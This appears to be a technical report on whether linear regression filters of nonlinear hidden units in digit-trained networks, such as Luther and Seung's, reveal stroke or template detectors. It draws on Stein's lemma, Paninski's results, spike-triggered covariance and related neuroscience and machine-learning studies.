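The dark band is not an artefact, however. Haufe and colleagues note that the right model depends on which variables the researcher wants to study. They wanted to learn where a brain process appears in the sensors, and a filter is misleading for that purpose. For a hidden unit, the image causes the response, and if the unit is linear and the filter is accurate, a coefficient of −1 means that raising that pixel's brightness by one lowers the response by one. The filter therefore shows how the unit would react to a changed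 image, while the pattern shows what the images have in common when the unit responds.

Feedforward weights can be either the filter or the pattern. In a first-layer unit without lateral connections, they are the filter. In Luther and Seung's linear network, the learning rule makes them equal to the response-weighted average, so they are the pattern, apart from centring and scale. The filter emerges only when the lateral connections act on them. At higher α, they are a version of the pattern weighted towards close matches. Pictures labelled "feedforward weights" in two papers may therefore show different things, depending on the learning rule and the lateral connections.

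## What does a linear filter mean when the unit is not linear?

A linear unit's filter shows how each pixel changes the response, regardless of the rest of the image. For a nonlinear unit, the same pixel may matter a lot in one image and not at all in another. Regression still fits a single coefficient for that pixel, and the coefficient depends on the images used in the fit as well as on the unit.

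Take a unit that adds up two pixels and subtracts 1, and responds with zero if the result is negative. If each pixel is either 0 or 1, the unit responds only when both are lit. It treats the two pixels identically, but its filter may not. Here are the filters from two collections of ten images, without a penalty:

| | Collection 1 | Collection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pixels lit | 4 | 4 |
| Left only | 1 | 4 |
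| Right only | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 4 | 1 |
| Filter, no intercept | (0.44, 0.44) | (0.17, 0.67) |
| Filter with intercept | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.80) |

In collection 2 the left pixel is lit in eight of the ten images, so whether the unit responds usually depends on the right pixel, and regression gives the right pixel the larger coefficient. The pixels are independent in this collection, so correlation between them does not explain the difference. If the regression includes an intercept, each pixel's coefficient is the average effect of switching that pixel on, which equals the fraction of images in which the other pixel is lit.

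### Gaussian inputs

This idea of an average effect becomes exact when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Write ∇y for the gradient of the response, which lists how fast y changes with each pixel at a given image. Stein's lemma states that

⟨yx⟩ = C⟨∇y⟩

so without a penalty the filter is

s = C⁻¹⟨yx⟩ = ⟨∇y⟩

The filter is the unit's gradient, averaged over the inputs. The proof takes one line. The Gaussian density p has the property that ∇p = −C⁻¹x p, and therefore

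C⁻¹⟨yx⟩ = −∫ y ∇p dx = ∫ p ∇y dx = ⟨∇y⟩

The middle step is integration by parts, and it works if the response has no jumps and doesn't grow too fast. With a penalty, the filter becomes (ρI + C)⁻¹C⟨∇y⟩, so the penalty blurs the average gradient just as it blurs a linear unit's true filter.

Now suppose the unit computes a weighted sum and then passes it through some curve g, so y = g(w·x). Its gradient is g′(w·x)w, which always points along w, and the filter is

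s = ⟨g′(w·x)⟩ w

The filter therefore has exactly the same shape as the weights, unless the average slope ⟨g′(w·x)⟩ is zero, in which case the filter is zero too. If g is zero below a threshold and rises with slope 1 above it, the average slope is the fraction of inputs that activate the unit. A unit that is active for 2% of the inputs has a filter equal to its weights multiplied by 0.02.

Paninski (2003), in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques*, traces results of this kind to a 1952 paper by Bussgang and proves a version for spiking neurons that doesn't require a Gaussian distribution or a smooth curve. The stimuli, once corrected for correlations, must have a radially symmetric distribution (one that looks the same after any rotation), and those that trigger spikes must have a non-zero mean along the true filter. Symmetry helps because, among stimuli that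 match the filter equally well, the part perpendicular to the filter points in every remaining direction equally often and averages out.

The same argument applies to Luther and Seung's network at α = 3, if we show it Gaussian white noise instead of digits. The filter of unit i would be 3/402 times Σⱼ Mᵢⱼwⱼ, where M holds the coefficients that combine the drives and 402 is the number of pixels plus two. Apart from the scale, a linear network with the same connections has the same filter. White noise would give a filter that depends only on the connections, but that filter would describe how the units respond to noise, which the network never saw in training.

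### Digits and natural images

Conversely, Paninski proves that if the corrected stimuli are not radially symmetric, the estimate converges to the wrong filter for at least one response curve, even with unlimited data. Natural signals usually lack this symmetry, so Paninski advises caution in interpreting filters estimated from them.

Digit images lack this property too. Their pixels are never negative, most of them are black, and the images fall into ten rough clusters. Regression still finds the right filter for a linear unit, because it recovers an exactly linear function from any sufficiently varied set of images. It is not guaranteed to find the right filter for a nonlinear unit.

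The correction for correlated pixels does not solve the problem. For example, three equally common images could have pixel values (−1, 1), (0, −2) and (1, 1). Each pixel averages zero and so does their product, so the pixels are uncorrelated. A unit that responds to pixel 1 when it is positive, and does not depend on pixel 2, gives responses of 0, 0 and 1. Its filter is (0.50, 0.17). Pixel 2 gets a positive coefficient because it is bright whenever the unit responds. C contains only the average products of pairs of pixels, so it does not capture this relationship and the correction cannot remove its effect.

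Meyer and colleagues simulated a case like this in their paper on discriminative learning. Their two stimulus dimensions were uncorrelated but had a skewed distribution, and the spike-triggered average pointed well away from the simulated neuron's true filter.

The clusters can also produce a filter for a unit whose gradient is zero at every image. Suppose a unit responds with 1 to every 3 and 0 to every other digit, and slight changes to these images don't affect its response. Regression would still return a clear filter, because 3s differ on average from the other digits. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, give the formula for images drawn from several Gaussian clusters: the covariance between image and response is the average covariance within the clusters plus the covariance between the clusters' mean images and their mean responses. Stein's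 lemma applies to the part within each cluster. The part between clusters depends only on which digits excite the unit and what those digits look like on average.

In real auditory neurons, the estimated filter can change with the stimuli. This filter is called the spectrotemporal receptive field, and it has one coefficient for each combination of sound frequency and time before the response. Laudanski, Edeline and Huetz (2012), in *Differences between Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields Derived from Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, estimated it twice for the same neurons of the auditory cortex, once with calls of the animals' own species and once with artificial sounds that had the same average power, spectral content and modulation spectrum. They found significant filters for 62% of the cells with the calls and 68% with the artificial sounds. In many of the cells with both, the preferred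 frequency, timing and overall shape differed by more than expected from a simulated linear neuron.

One explanation is that the neurons adapt to the kind of sound they are hearing. Christianson, Sahani and Linden (2008) had already pointed to another in *The Consequences of Response Nonlinearities for Interpretation of Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields*. If the true response function is nonlinear, a linear fit can change with the stimuli even though the neuron does not, because two sets of sounds with matched spectra can still differ in higher-order structure.

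A frozen network can't adapt, so if a hidden unit's filter differs between two large sets of images, the cause must be the fit (or the penalty, which acts differently when C changes). We can easily test any filter that looks meaningful by fitting it again on, say, only the 3s and 8s, or only the thin handwriting, and seeing whether it still looks the same.

### When the filter vanishes

In Luther and Seung's network at α = 2, every unit gives the same response to an image x and to −x, the image with every pixel multiplied by −1. Each unit's drive depends on the square of the cosine between the image and the unit's weights, so changing the image's sign leaves every drive, and therefore every response, unchanged.

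If the inputs include −x as often as x, and each unit gives the same response y to both, the products yx and −yx cancel in pairs and ⟨yx⟩ = 0. All 800 filters are then zero, whatever the penalty. This would happen with zero-mean white noise. It is the exception to the Gaussian result, because the response rises on one side of zero exactly as fast as it falls on the other, so its average slope is zero.

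The network nevertheless has clear filters for digits at α = 2, because a digit's pixels are never negative and the data contain no reversed images. Similarly, the best straight-line fit to y = z² is flat and explains none of the variance when z is spread evenly between −1 and 1, but it has a slope of 1 and explains 94% of the variance when z is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

We could demonstrate this on the trained networks by adding to the 70,000 digits a copy of each with the sign of every pixel flipped, then fitting the filters again. At α = 2 and α = 4, every filter would vanish. At α = 1 and α = 3, every filter would stay the same, because flipping the sign of the image also flips the sign of the response, which leaves both yx and C unchanged. The strokes at α = 2 therefore describe how the units respond to handwritten digits, and may not apply to other kinds of input.

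Physiologists face the same problem with complex cells in the visual cortex. Unlike a simple cell, a complex cell responds in much the same way to a pattern and its reverse, such as a light bar on a dark ground and a dark bar on a light one. Its spike-triggered average is therefore close to blank, even though the cell may be highly selective for the bar's orientation. Luther and Seung liken their nonlinear units to simple cells because a change in contrast rescales the responses without altering the tuning. However, the units at α = 2 are more like complex cells in that their responses do not depend on the sign of the input.

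Few cells are perfectly symmetric, so in principle enough data would reveal a filter. Paninski works out how much is enough. For uncorrelated Gaussian stimuli with standard deviation σ, the angle between the estimated and true filters is roughly

σ√(d − 1) / (m√N)

where d is the number of pixels, N is the number of spikes, and m is the mean of the spike-triggering stimuli along the true filter. With 400 pixels and m = σ, getting within 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, takes around 40,000 spikes. For a more symmetric cell with m = 0.1σ, it takes 4 million. A blank or noisy filter is therefore weak evidence that a cell ignores the stimulus.

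### Measuring variance explained

The usual measure of how well a filter predicts a unit's response is the variance explained,

R² = 1 − ⟨(y − ŷ)²⟩ / ⟨(y − ȳ)²⟩

where ŷ is the predicted response and ȳ is the mean response. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a filter that does no better than guessing the mean every time. On new images it can be negative.

Some software divides by ⟨y²⟩ instead when the fit has no intercept, which gives a higher score. In collection 1 above, the filter without an intercept scores 0.89 by that measure and 0.81 by the formula here. Comparing published values therefore requires knowing which formula each paper used.

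To calculate R² for a digit network, we fit the filters and choose ρ using only the 60,000 training images. We then run the other 10,000 images through the network and compare the units' responses with the filters' predictions. This gives one R² per unit, and a histogram of all 800 values is more informative than their average.

Testing on separate images matters most when the fit uses few images. If we fit 400 coefficients and an intercept to 1,000 images without a penalty, the filter will appear to explain about 40% of the variance even if the responses are random numbers. On new images, it would do worse than predicting the mean response. With 60,000 images, the effect is negligible.

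Part of the variance in a neuron's response is noise that no model could predict, so researchers often consider only the reliable part, which repeats when they play the same stimulus again. Sahani and Linden studied the primary auditory cortex in *How Linear are Auditory Cortical Responses?*. Linear filters capture less than half of the reliable variance there, according to *Input-Specific Gain Modulation by Local Sensory Context Shapes Cortical and Thalamic Responses*. An artificial unit usually has no such noise, so any variance a well-estimated filter doesn't explain must come from the unit's nonlinearity or from the penalty, and refitting with a much smaller ρ separates the two.

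A low R² means that the response is far from a weighted sum of pixels over these images, but the filter may still have the right shape. Suppose a unit receives Gaussian inputs and responds with the amount by which w·x exceeds a threshold. The filter explains 73% of the variance when the threshold is at the mean of w·x, but only 9% when the threshold is two standard deviations higher. In both cases the filter is exactly proportional to w. R² is low for the higher threshold because the unit is silent for 98% of the inputs, and a linear function fits such a response poorly. Luther and Seung's units are also quiet for most images when α is above 1, so some of them could have a low R² and still have an informative filter.

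A high R² also doesn't guarantee that the filter correctly shows which pixels the unit depends on. The two collections at the start of this section give different filters for the same unit, and with an intercept each explains 83% of the variance. In the example with three images, the filter with an intercept has a nonzero coefficient on a pixel that doesn't affect the unit, yet it predicts every response perfectly, because two coefficients and an intercept can fit any three responses to those images. A high R² does mean that the filter predicts responses to similar images well.

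When R² is low, it helps to plot each response against the filter's prediction, with one point per image. If the points lie close to a curve, a single filter followed by that curve describes the unit well, and we can fit the curve and calculate R² again. For the unit with the high threshold, the plot would be flat and then rise in a straight line, and the new R² would be 1. If the points are widely scattered around any curve, the response depends on patterns that the filter doesn't contain.

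### Adding more than one filter

Spike-triggered covariance can find patterns that the spike-triggered average misses. It compares the covariance of the stimuli that precede spikes with the covariance of all the stimuli. For example, a complex cell fires when its preferred pattern is strongly present with either sign, so the stimuli that trigger spikes vary more than usual along that pattern, even though their mean is near zero. After a correction for correlated pixels, the eigenvectors of the difference between the two covariance matrices give the patterns that raise or lower the firing rate.

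A hidden unit has a graded response instead of spikes, so we use the response as a weight and calculate ⟨(y − ȳ)xxᵀ⟩. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero, applying integration by parts twice gives

C⁻¹⟨(y − ȳ)xxᵀ⟩C⁻¹ = ⟨∇²y⟩

where ∇²y is the matrix of second derivatives of the response. If y = (w·x)², this matrix is 2wwᵀ. Its only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue points along w, so the method recovers the weights that the linear filter missed entirely. It can't recover their sign, but the sign makes no difference to this unit.

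The method places even stricter requirements on its inputs than the average does. Paninski shows that radial symmetry is no longer enough and that only Gaussian stimuli work for every response curve. He and Odelia Schwartz constructed an example with radially symmetric stimuli in which the estimate is perpendicular to the true filter, however much data there is. This can happen because, in a non-Gaussian distribution, a stimulus that is strong along one direction may also tend to be strong along the others. Selecting stimuli by their match to the filter then changes their spread along directions that don't affect the neuron's response.

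For Luther and Seung's network at α = 2, we can avoid the problem, because the drive equals (w·x)²/(|w||x|). Substituting this into the formula for the responses gives

yᵢ = xᵀQᵢx / |x|, where Qᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ / |wⱼ|

A unit's response, multiplied by the length of the image, is exactly a quadratic function of the pixels. The matrix Qᵢ of this function depends only on the connections, so it is the same for every image. Its eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues are patterns that raise the response, and those with negative eigenvalues are patterns that lower it. Luther and Seung don't report drawing these eigenvectors. If the eigenvectors looked like strokes, they would be much stronger evidence than the linear filters, because they don't depend on the choice of images or on a ridge penalty.

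Other networks don't have such a convenient form. One general approach is to search for the pattern most informative about the response. For a candidate pattern v, we calculate v·x for every stimulus x and compare its distribution over all stimuli with its distribution over those that triggered a spike. If v is irrelevant to the neuron, the two distributions are usually similar. The search adjusts v until they differ as much as possible.

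Paninski proves that, under weak conditions, estimators of this type converge on the correct filter for almost any distribution of stimuli. The proof relies on the fact that processing data can't add information. If the neuron's firing depends on the stimulus only through its match to the true filter, no other pattern can be more informative. The version that measures the difference as mutual information is called maximally informative dimensions. Meyer and colleagues note that its search may stop at a pattern that is not the best one, particularly when data are scarce.

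These methods would need adapting for a hidden unit, for instance by counting the strongest 5% of its responses as spikes. They also assume that a few patterns are enough, which may not be true in a network where each response combines the drives of 800 units. In that case, the search would find only the most informative of many relevant patterns.

We can also extend the regression by adding the product of every pair of pixels as an extra input. The coefficients of the products form a matrix, and we can draw its eigenvectors as images. But a 20×20 image has 80,200 products, counting squares, so a quadratic fit has more coefficients than MNIST has digits. It needs either a strong penalty or some other source of information.

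### Polynomial approximations of a digit classifier

Belrose and Rigg approximate networks with one hidden layer by linear and quadratic functions. They assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians, which lets them calculate the averages in the regression formula from the weights, without running any images through the network.

Their linear fit is the centred regression from earlier in this report with no penalty. Stein's lemma makes the result easy to interpret when the inputs follow a single Gaussian. If the hidden units are zero below a threshold and linear above it, the coefficients for an output are the sum of the units' input weights, each multiplied by the probability that the unit is active and by the strength of its connection to the output.

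Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a classifier trained on MNIST, modelling each digit as a separate Gaussian. This is a reasonable approximation, since people find it hard to tell samples from such a model apart from real digits. The linear fit has a closed-form solution. The exact quadratic fit was too large to compute, because full-size MNIST images have 307,720 products of pixels and the covariance matrix of those products wouldn't fit in a graphics card's memory. So they started from the solution for white noise and refined it by gradient descent on samples from the Gaussian mixture.

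At the end of training, the quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Belrose and Rigg give no final figure for the linear fit, but they plot its unexplained variance over training. The linear fit's unexplained variance fell slightly over the first few hundred steps, then rose sharply from somewhere between 500 and 1,000 steps until about 4,000. The quadratic fit's unexplained variance stayed nearly constant during that rise. They interpret this as a stage in which the network learns to use relationships between pairs of pixels.

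Belrose and Rigg also drew the coefficients for the output that detects a 3. Both the linear coefficients and the leading eigenvector of the quadratic fit came to resemble a 3, though the eigenvector took longer. The pictures were clearest between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps. After that, the picture of the eigenvector developed artefacts, which they attribute to overfitting.

In the most useful part of the study, Belrose and Rigg tested whether the network relies on what the linear fit captures. The linear coefficients for the ten outputs span ten directions in the 784-dimensional space of images. When Belrose and Rigg removed the four most important directions from every test image, the network's accuracy dropped below 50%. When they removed all ten, it fell to about chance, although people could still read the digits. Ten random directions would contain only about 1.3% of an image's energy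 on average, so such a large effect is good evidence that the linear fit found directions the network relies on.

These results don't transfer directly to Luther and Seung's filters. Belrose and Rigg measured R² on samples from the Gaussian mixture, not on real digits, and they approximated the outputs of a classifier, whereas Luther and Seung approximated hidden units trained without labels. But we could still apply the test to a hidden unit by removing the filter's direction from each image and measuring how much the unit's response changes.

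### Fitting a network first

Costabile, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Model discovery to link neural activity to behavioral tasks*, use a different method, called MINE, to estimate the receptive fields of real neurons. MINE trains a small convolutional network to predict a neuron's activity from the stimuli and the animal's behaviour, then calculates the network's first and second derivatives at the average input. The first derivatives serve as a linear receptive field, and the eigenvectors of the second-derivative matrix give further, nonlinear ones.

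They compared MINE with a direct quadratic regression on a simulated neuron that had two receptive fields. The output of one passed through an asymmetric curve, so a linear filter should detect it, while the output of the other passed through a symmetric curve, which hides it from a linear filter, as in a complex cell. When the stimulus was white noise, both methods recovered both receptive fields almost perfectly.

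When the stimulus varied slowly, as natural ones often do, direct regression without a penalty failed to recover either. Neighbouring time points are then nearly equal, which causes the same problem as similar neighbouring pixels in digit images. A heavy ridge penalty brought the direct fit almost up to MINE's level, which suggests that the problem was the lack of regularisation more than regression itself. MINE is also regularised, since its network's nearly 14,000 parameters behaved like fewer than 50 free ones, about as many as in the successful ridge fits.

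The comparison also clearly shows that a bad filter can predict well. With little training data, ridge regression with the lighter penalty predicted new responses better than MINE did, but the receptive fields it produced were unusable. At both penalties, the receptive fields got worse with very large amounts of data. Costabile and colleagues suspect that the balance between the penalty and the prediction error shifted. If the errors are summed over samples, a fixed penalty does become relatively weaker as data accumulate.

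MINE also includes a test for nonlinearity. Costabile and colleagues measure how much of the trained network's output its linear approximation explains, and class the neuron as nonlinear if it explains less than 80%. In simulations, this cut-off kept the false positive and false negative rates below 5%. In recordings from mouse cortex, only 3% of the signals that MINE could predict counted as nonlinear. They caution that each signal blends the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, and that averaging can hide the nonlinearity of individual cells. Averaging over many hidden units could likewise make them look more linear than they are.

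*Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* trained a deep network to predict how neurons respond to speech. The network explained more variance than a single linear filter for most of the neurons, and its gradient at each moment provided a separate filter. Comparing those filters over time showed whether a neuron changed only the strength of its tuning or also the shape. For a hidden unit, we can skip the training, because the network already exists and we can calculate its derivatives at any image. A derivative describes only small changes around one image, so it doesn't replace the regression filter. For example, the unit with a threshold two standard deviations above the mean has a gradient of zero at the average input, which would suggest that it responds to nothing. Calculating the gradient at many inputs shows more of what the unit responds to.

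## Does a stroke-like or digit-like filter show that the unit detects strokes or digits?

A stroke-like filter can suggest that a unit detects a stroke but can't establish it, because the filter is fitted to whole digits, where a stroke rarely appears alone. In the ordinary sense, a stroke detector responds strongly to the stroke alone, loses most of its response when we erase the stroke from a digit, and responds similarly whichever digit the stroke belongs to.

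### The case for taking the pictures at face value

The filters change with α, from unreadable patterns to small regions to whole digits, while the images and the penalty stay the same. This is the best argument that the filters show what the units detect.

There is also a reason to expect templates at high α. Luther and Seung found that the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between images become more equal as α rises. This happens because a high power pushes most similarities towards zero. If α were extremely high, each image would be similar only to near-copies of itself, so a unit could match the similarities only by responding to a small group of almost identical digits.

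The learning rule favours units that respond to images resembling one another, and the sparse responses at α = 2 and above are consistent with this. So the units probably become more selective as α rises, but it is harder to establish what each one is selective for.

### Rival explanations

The penalty may have lengthened the strokes. It spreads a local filter over pixels that are usually lit together, and at ρ = 0.1 the effect can hide the difference between two quite different units. In the earlier example of two pixels with second moments of 1 and 0.9, compare a unit that reads only pixel 1 with a unit that reads both:

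| True filter | Estimate at ρ = 0.1 | Estimate at ρ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.73, 0.23) | (0.995, 0.005) |
| (0.7, 0.2) | (0.55, 0.30) | (0.70, 0.20) |

The estimates at ρ = 0.1 suggest that each unit depends on both pixels. With the smaller penalty, the second coefficient nearly vanishes for the first unit but remains for the second. Likewise, if the strokes at α = 2 are real, they should keep their length as ρ falls, though they may get noisier. If the penalty produced them, they should shrink to shorter segments or spots.

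The mean image could also add structure to the filters, because using uncentred moments adds the same pattern to every filter, in proportion to the unit's intercept. This pattern can't make one filter look like a 3 and another like a 7, so it is a poor explanation for the templates at α = 4. It could add a shared stroke or blob to many filters at α = 2.

Centring the data removes the shared pattern. We can see this pattern by randomly shuffling the responses across images and fitting the uncentred filter again. The response-weighted average is then roughly the mean response times the mean image, so the filter is roughly what we would get for a unit that responded equally to every image. If a real filter shares structure with its shuffled version, that structure is not evidence of what the unit detects.

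Selective display is a simpler worry, and measuring the size of all 800 filters would settle it. Tubiana and Monasson (2016), in *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, use a suitable measure for the weights of a different network trained on MNIST, the participation ratio:

(Σᵢ wᵢ²)² / Σᵢ wᵢ⁴

If K coefficients are equal in size and the rest are zero, the ratio is K, so a stroke that covers 40 pixels evenly has a ratio of 40. Random Gaussian coefficients on 400 pixels have a ratio of about 133. The ratio doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so scattering the stroke's 40 pixels across the image wouldn't change it.

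People are also quick to see strokes in blotchy patterns. We can guard against this by mixing the real filters with control filters, hiding which is which, and asking several people to pick out the ones that look like strokes. Good controls would come from units that have the same nonlinearity and receive the same images, but wouldn't be expected to detect strokes.

An untrained network with α = 2 provides one set of filters for comparison. Luther and Seung start training with random Gaussian weights and no inhibition between different units, so each untrained unit outputs its own drive. Averaged over random weights, that drive depends only on the length of the image vector. If most untrained units still have stroke-like filters, the strokes come from the images and the regression. The network with α = 1 can't rule this out, because its units are linear.

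Rotating the trained network's responses, as suggested earlier, gives another set of units for comparison. If people find as many stroke-like filters among the rotated units as among the original ones, the filters give no reason to single out the original units as stroke detectors.

Held-out R² is useful for rejecting filters that predict almost nothing, but it can't replace the rotated control. A rotation changes neither the total variance of the responses nor the total squared prediction error, so the average R² of the 800 units, weighted by their variances, stays exactly the same. Filters that look like clear strokes can therefore have the same average R² as filters that look like jumbles.

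Of all these checks, Luther and Seung report only the comparison with α = 1.

### Showing the unit altered digits

Regression can't separate the effects of strokes that always occur together, and none of the checks so far addresses this. If a crossbar and the diagonal below it always appeared together in the data, as they do in most 7s, a unit that responds to the crossbar would respond to the same images as a unit that responds to the diagonal.

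We can test the unit directly by making images in which the parts appear separately and showing them to it. For example, we could take a set of 7s, cut the crossbar out of each, and record the unit's response to the crossbar alone, to the digit without the crossbar, and to the whole digit.

For α = 2, we can work out what different units should do. Take the simplest form that a response can have at this exponent, (u·x)²/|x|, where u is one fixed pattern. Suppose that the crossbar and the diagonal each make up a quarter of the digit's energy (its sum of squared pixels), and that they share no pixels with each other or with the rest of the digit. The responses, as multiples of the response to the whole digit, are:

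| What the pattern u matches | Crossbar alone | Digit without the crossbar |
|---|---|---|
| Crossbar | 2.00 | 0 |
| Diagonal | 0 | 1.15 |
| Crossbar and diagonal | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Whole digit | 0.13 | 0.65 |

A crossbar detector responds twice as strongly to the crossbar alone as to the whole 7, because the response depends on the cosine between the image and the pattern, and ink elsewhere in the image lowers the cosine. A whole-digit template responds to the crossbar at only an eighth of its full strength. The four cases differ enough that even a rough experiment could distinguish them.

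Real units combine input from many units, so their responses won't match any row exactly. The experiment would still show whether the crossbar is sufficient for a strong response and whether it is necessary. As a control, we should also erase an equal amount of ink from another part of the digit, because any erasure changes the length of the image vector and leaves cut edges.

But the network was not trained on isolated crossbars, so its response to them may not reflect how it handles ordinary digits. We can avoid this problem by checking the labels of the ordinary digit images that excite a unit most. These images should include many 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s if the unit detects vertical strokes, whereas most should come from one class if it is a digit template. Luther and Seung report neither these labels nor any test with altered digits.

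### From features to templates in other networks

Nobody has tested the digit network in this way, but other networks trained on MNIST provide some independent evidence. In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, Krotov and Hopfield (2016) found that a classifier changed from features to templates when they raised an exponent, n, that plays a role similar to α.

Their classifier has 2,000 hidden units, which they call memories. Each memory holds one weight for each of 784 pixels and ten more weights that link it to the digit labels. The network is an associative memory, a model that completes a partial pattern from stored ones, and here the image is the partial pattern and the label is the missing part. To choose a label, the network minimises an energy:

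E = −Σ F(z), with F(z) = zⁿ for positive z and 0 otherwise

where z is the dot product of a memory with the image and label together, and the sum runs over all the memories.

Suppose a memory's z is 80% of the best-matching memory's. It contributes 64% as much as the best match at n = 2, but only 0.1% as much at n = 30. A decision therefore depends on many memories at low n and almost entirely on one at high n. Krotov and Hopfield argue that at high n, one memory must then hold all the information about a digit.

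"Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition" shows the pixel weights of 25 randomly selected memories from each of four networks, trained with n = 2, 3, 20 and 30. At n = 2 and 3, no memory looks like a digit, and each looks like a pattern that might help to recognise several digits. At n = 20, many are recognisable digits. At n = 30, most are whole digits or large portions of digits, and a few are features.

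Krotov and Hopfield also measured the change without relying on the pictures. They counted how many digits each memory supported, meaning how many of its ten label weights were close to +1 rather than −1. Most memories at low n supported three to five digits, while more than 40% of those at n = 30 supported only one. For each test image, they also counted the memories that contributed more than 0.9 times as much as the largest contributor. At n = 30, more than 8,000 of the 10,000 images had no such memory besides the largest contributor itself.

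The error rate remained competitive even at n = 20. Luther and Seung's accuracies were nearly identical at α = 2, 3 and 4. In both cases, networks whose filters looked quite different classified digits about equally well, so good accuracy is not evidence that the units detect either strokes or templates.

The comparison between n and α is loose. Krotov and Hopfield show that their classifier is equivalent to an ordinary network with one hidden layer, in which a hidden unit's response is proportional to the (n − 1)th power of its weighted sum, or zero if the sum is negative. So α corresponds more closely to n − 1 than to n. Nearly all of Luther and Seung's weights look like digits at α = 4, which would correspond to n = 5. Krotov and Hopfield show no memories between n = 3 and n = 20, so we don't know whether theirs change at a similar point.

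The two networks also differ in ways that could affect the pictures. Luther and Seung's network raises a cosine to a power, learns without labels and has lateral inhibition, while Krotov and Hopfield's raises the dot product itself to a power, learns from labels and has no lateral connections. Krotov and Hopfield also changed settings besides n, including the even power to which their training error raises each mistake. That power was 4, 6 or 8 for the networks with small n and about 60 for n = 20 and 30. The exponent n is probably the main cause of the change, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

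More importantly, their pictures show weights, not regression filters, and the features at low n don't look like strokes. Their result is therefore evidence for the growth towards whole digits as α rises, but not for the strokes at α = 2.

Templates may not require a high exponent. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) reports prototype behaviour in the traditional Hopfield network, which corresponds to n = 2. Krotov and Hopfield found only features at that exponent. *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2025) treats the change from features to prototypes as well known, but describes the exact mechanisms of the dense associative memory as "still nebulous".

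The better evidence for strokes comes from Tubiana and Monasson. They set every pixel in the training images fully on or off, then trained a restricted Boltzmann machine with 400 hidden units on them without labels. This type of network learns to generate images like those in its training set. Each hidden unit is inactive below a threshold and responds linearly above it.

After training, each unit had positive and negative weights concentrated in a small part of the image, and Tubiana and Monasson describe the weights as elementary strokes. Across all 400 units, the participation ratio fell during training to about a tenth of the number of pixels. The training did not explicitly reward sparse weights.

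The strokes also combine as expected when the network generates a digit. On average, about 240 units are silent and about 20 are strongly active. If each strongly active unit covers a tenth of the image, together they cover it about twice over. Different combinations of active units produce different versions of the same digit, including some that are not in the training set but closely match test images.

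This network has no lateral connections, so each unit's weights already show what it responds to. Finding this out takes no regression, ridge penalty or uncentred average, so several of the rival explanations don't apply. Strokes can therefore be real features of a network trained on digits without labels. This makes Luther and Seung's reading of their filters at α = 2 more plausible, but the evidence comes from a different network.

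Tubiana and Monasson's equations also show why a nonlinear response matters. If the hidden units are linear, the probability of an image depends on the weights only through the products Jᵢⱼ = Σ wᵢwⱼ, where the sum runs over the hidden units. Rotating the weights among the hidden units can turn strokes into arbitrary mixtures of strokes without changing these products, so the mixtures fit the data equally well, as in Luther and Seung's network at α = 1.

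Their work doesn't show strokes turning into templates, however. They suggest that responses growing faster than linearly could affect the features, and cite Krotov and Hopfield, but they didn't test this. Their hidden units have the same form of response as Krotov and Hopfield's at n = 2, but learned strokes while the classifier's units didn't. So the training objective and the network's other constraints, not just the exponent, must affect which features a network learns.

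### Local filters in data without strokes

A local filter can also appear when the data contain no strokes or other objects. In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) trained small networks on artificial signals, typically 40 numbers arranged in a ring, in which neighbouring numbers are correlated. The task was to tell signals with short-range correlations from signals with longer-range ones. Under some conditions, each unit's weights settled into a bump covering only a few neighbouring inputs.

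Whether this happens depends mainly on the distribution of a single input's values, especially its excess kurtosis. For an input with mean zero, excess kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the square of the variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and positive for an input that is usually near zero and occasionally very large. Its lowest possible value is −2, which occurs when the input is +1 or −1 equally often.

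Lufkin, Saxe and Grant derived an equation for how the weights, w, of a single unit change early in training. In slightly simplified form, it is

dw/dt ∝ φ(Σ₁w/√(wᵀΣ₁w)) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w

where Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the signals with short and long correlations. The second term limits the overall size of the weights. The first determines their shape, through a function φ that depends on the distribution of a single input and acts on each entry separately.

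If φ grows faster than in proportion to its argument, large entries grow relative to small ones and a bump forms. For example, if the arguments at two positions are 0.9 and 0.3, φ at the first is 3.9 times φ at the second when the inputs are ±1. With Gaussian inputs the ratio is exactly 3, the same as the ratio of the arguments, so the larger entry does not grow relative to the smaller one. Sufficiently negative excess kurtosis therefore leads to local weights, while positive excess kurtosis leads to weights that oscillate across the whole input.

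Simulations supported this. Across 30 random starting points for each distribution, the weights were consistently local when the excess kurtosis was negative enough and spread out when it was positive. In 26 of 28 runs with one kind of ±1 signal, the equation also predicted exactly where the bump would appear. In networks with ten hidden units and trainable output weights, most but not all of the units shown became local on data with negative excess kurtosis.

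The shape of a learned filter depends on more than the excess kurtosis of the inputs. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant prove that, under mild conditions, a single unit's weights settle into a sine wave when the inputs have an elliptical distribution (one whose surfaces of equal probability are ellipses, as with a Gaussian), whatever its kurtosis. The effect of kurtosis also depends on the learning method. Independent component analysis, which searches for filters whose outputs are as far from Gaussian as possible, found local filters in data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66.

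The theory doesn't apply directly to handwritten digits. It assumes that every position in the input has the same statistics and that a signal is as likely as its negative, whereas digits sit in the middle of the image and their pixels are never negative. Digit pixels also vary widely in excess kurtosis. If we treat a pixel as either on or off, its excess kurtosis is negative only when it is on in 21% to 79% of the images. That may hold for many pixels near the centre but not for those near the border. The theory also doesn't include lateral inhibition, and the weights it produces lack the preferred orientation that a stroke detector needs.

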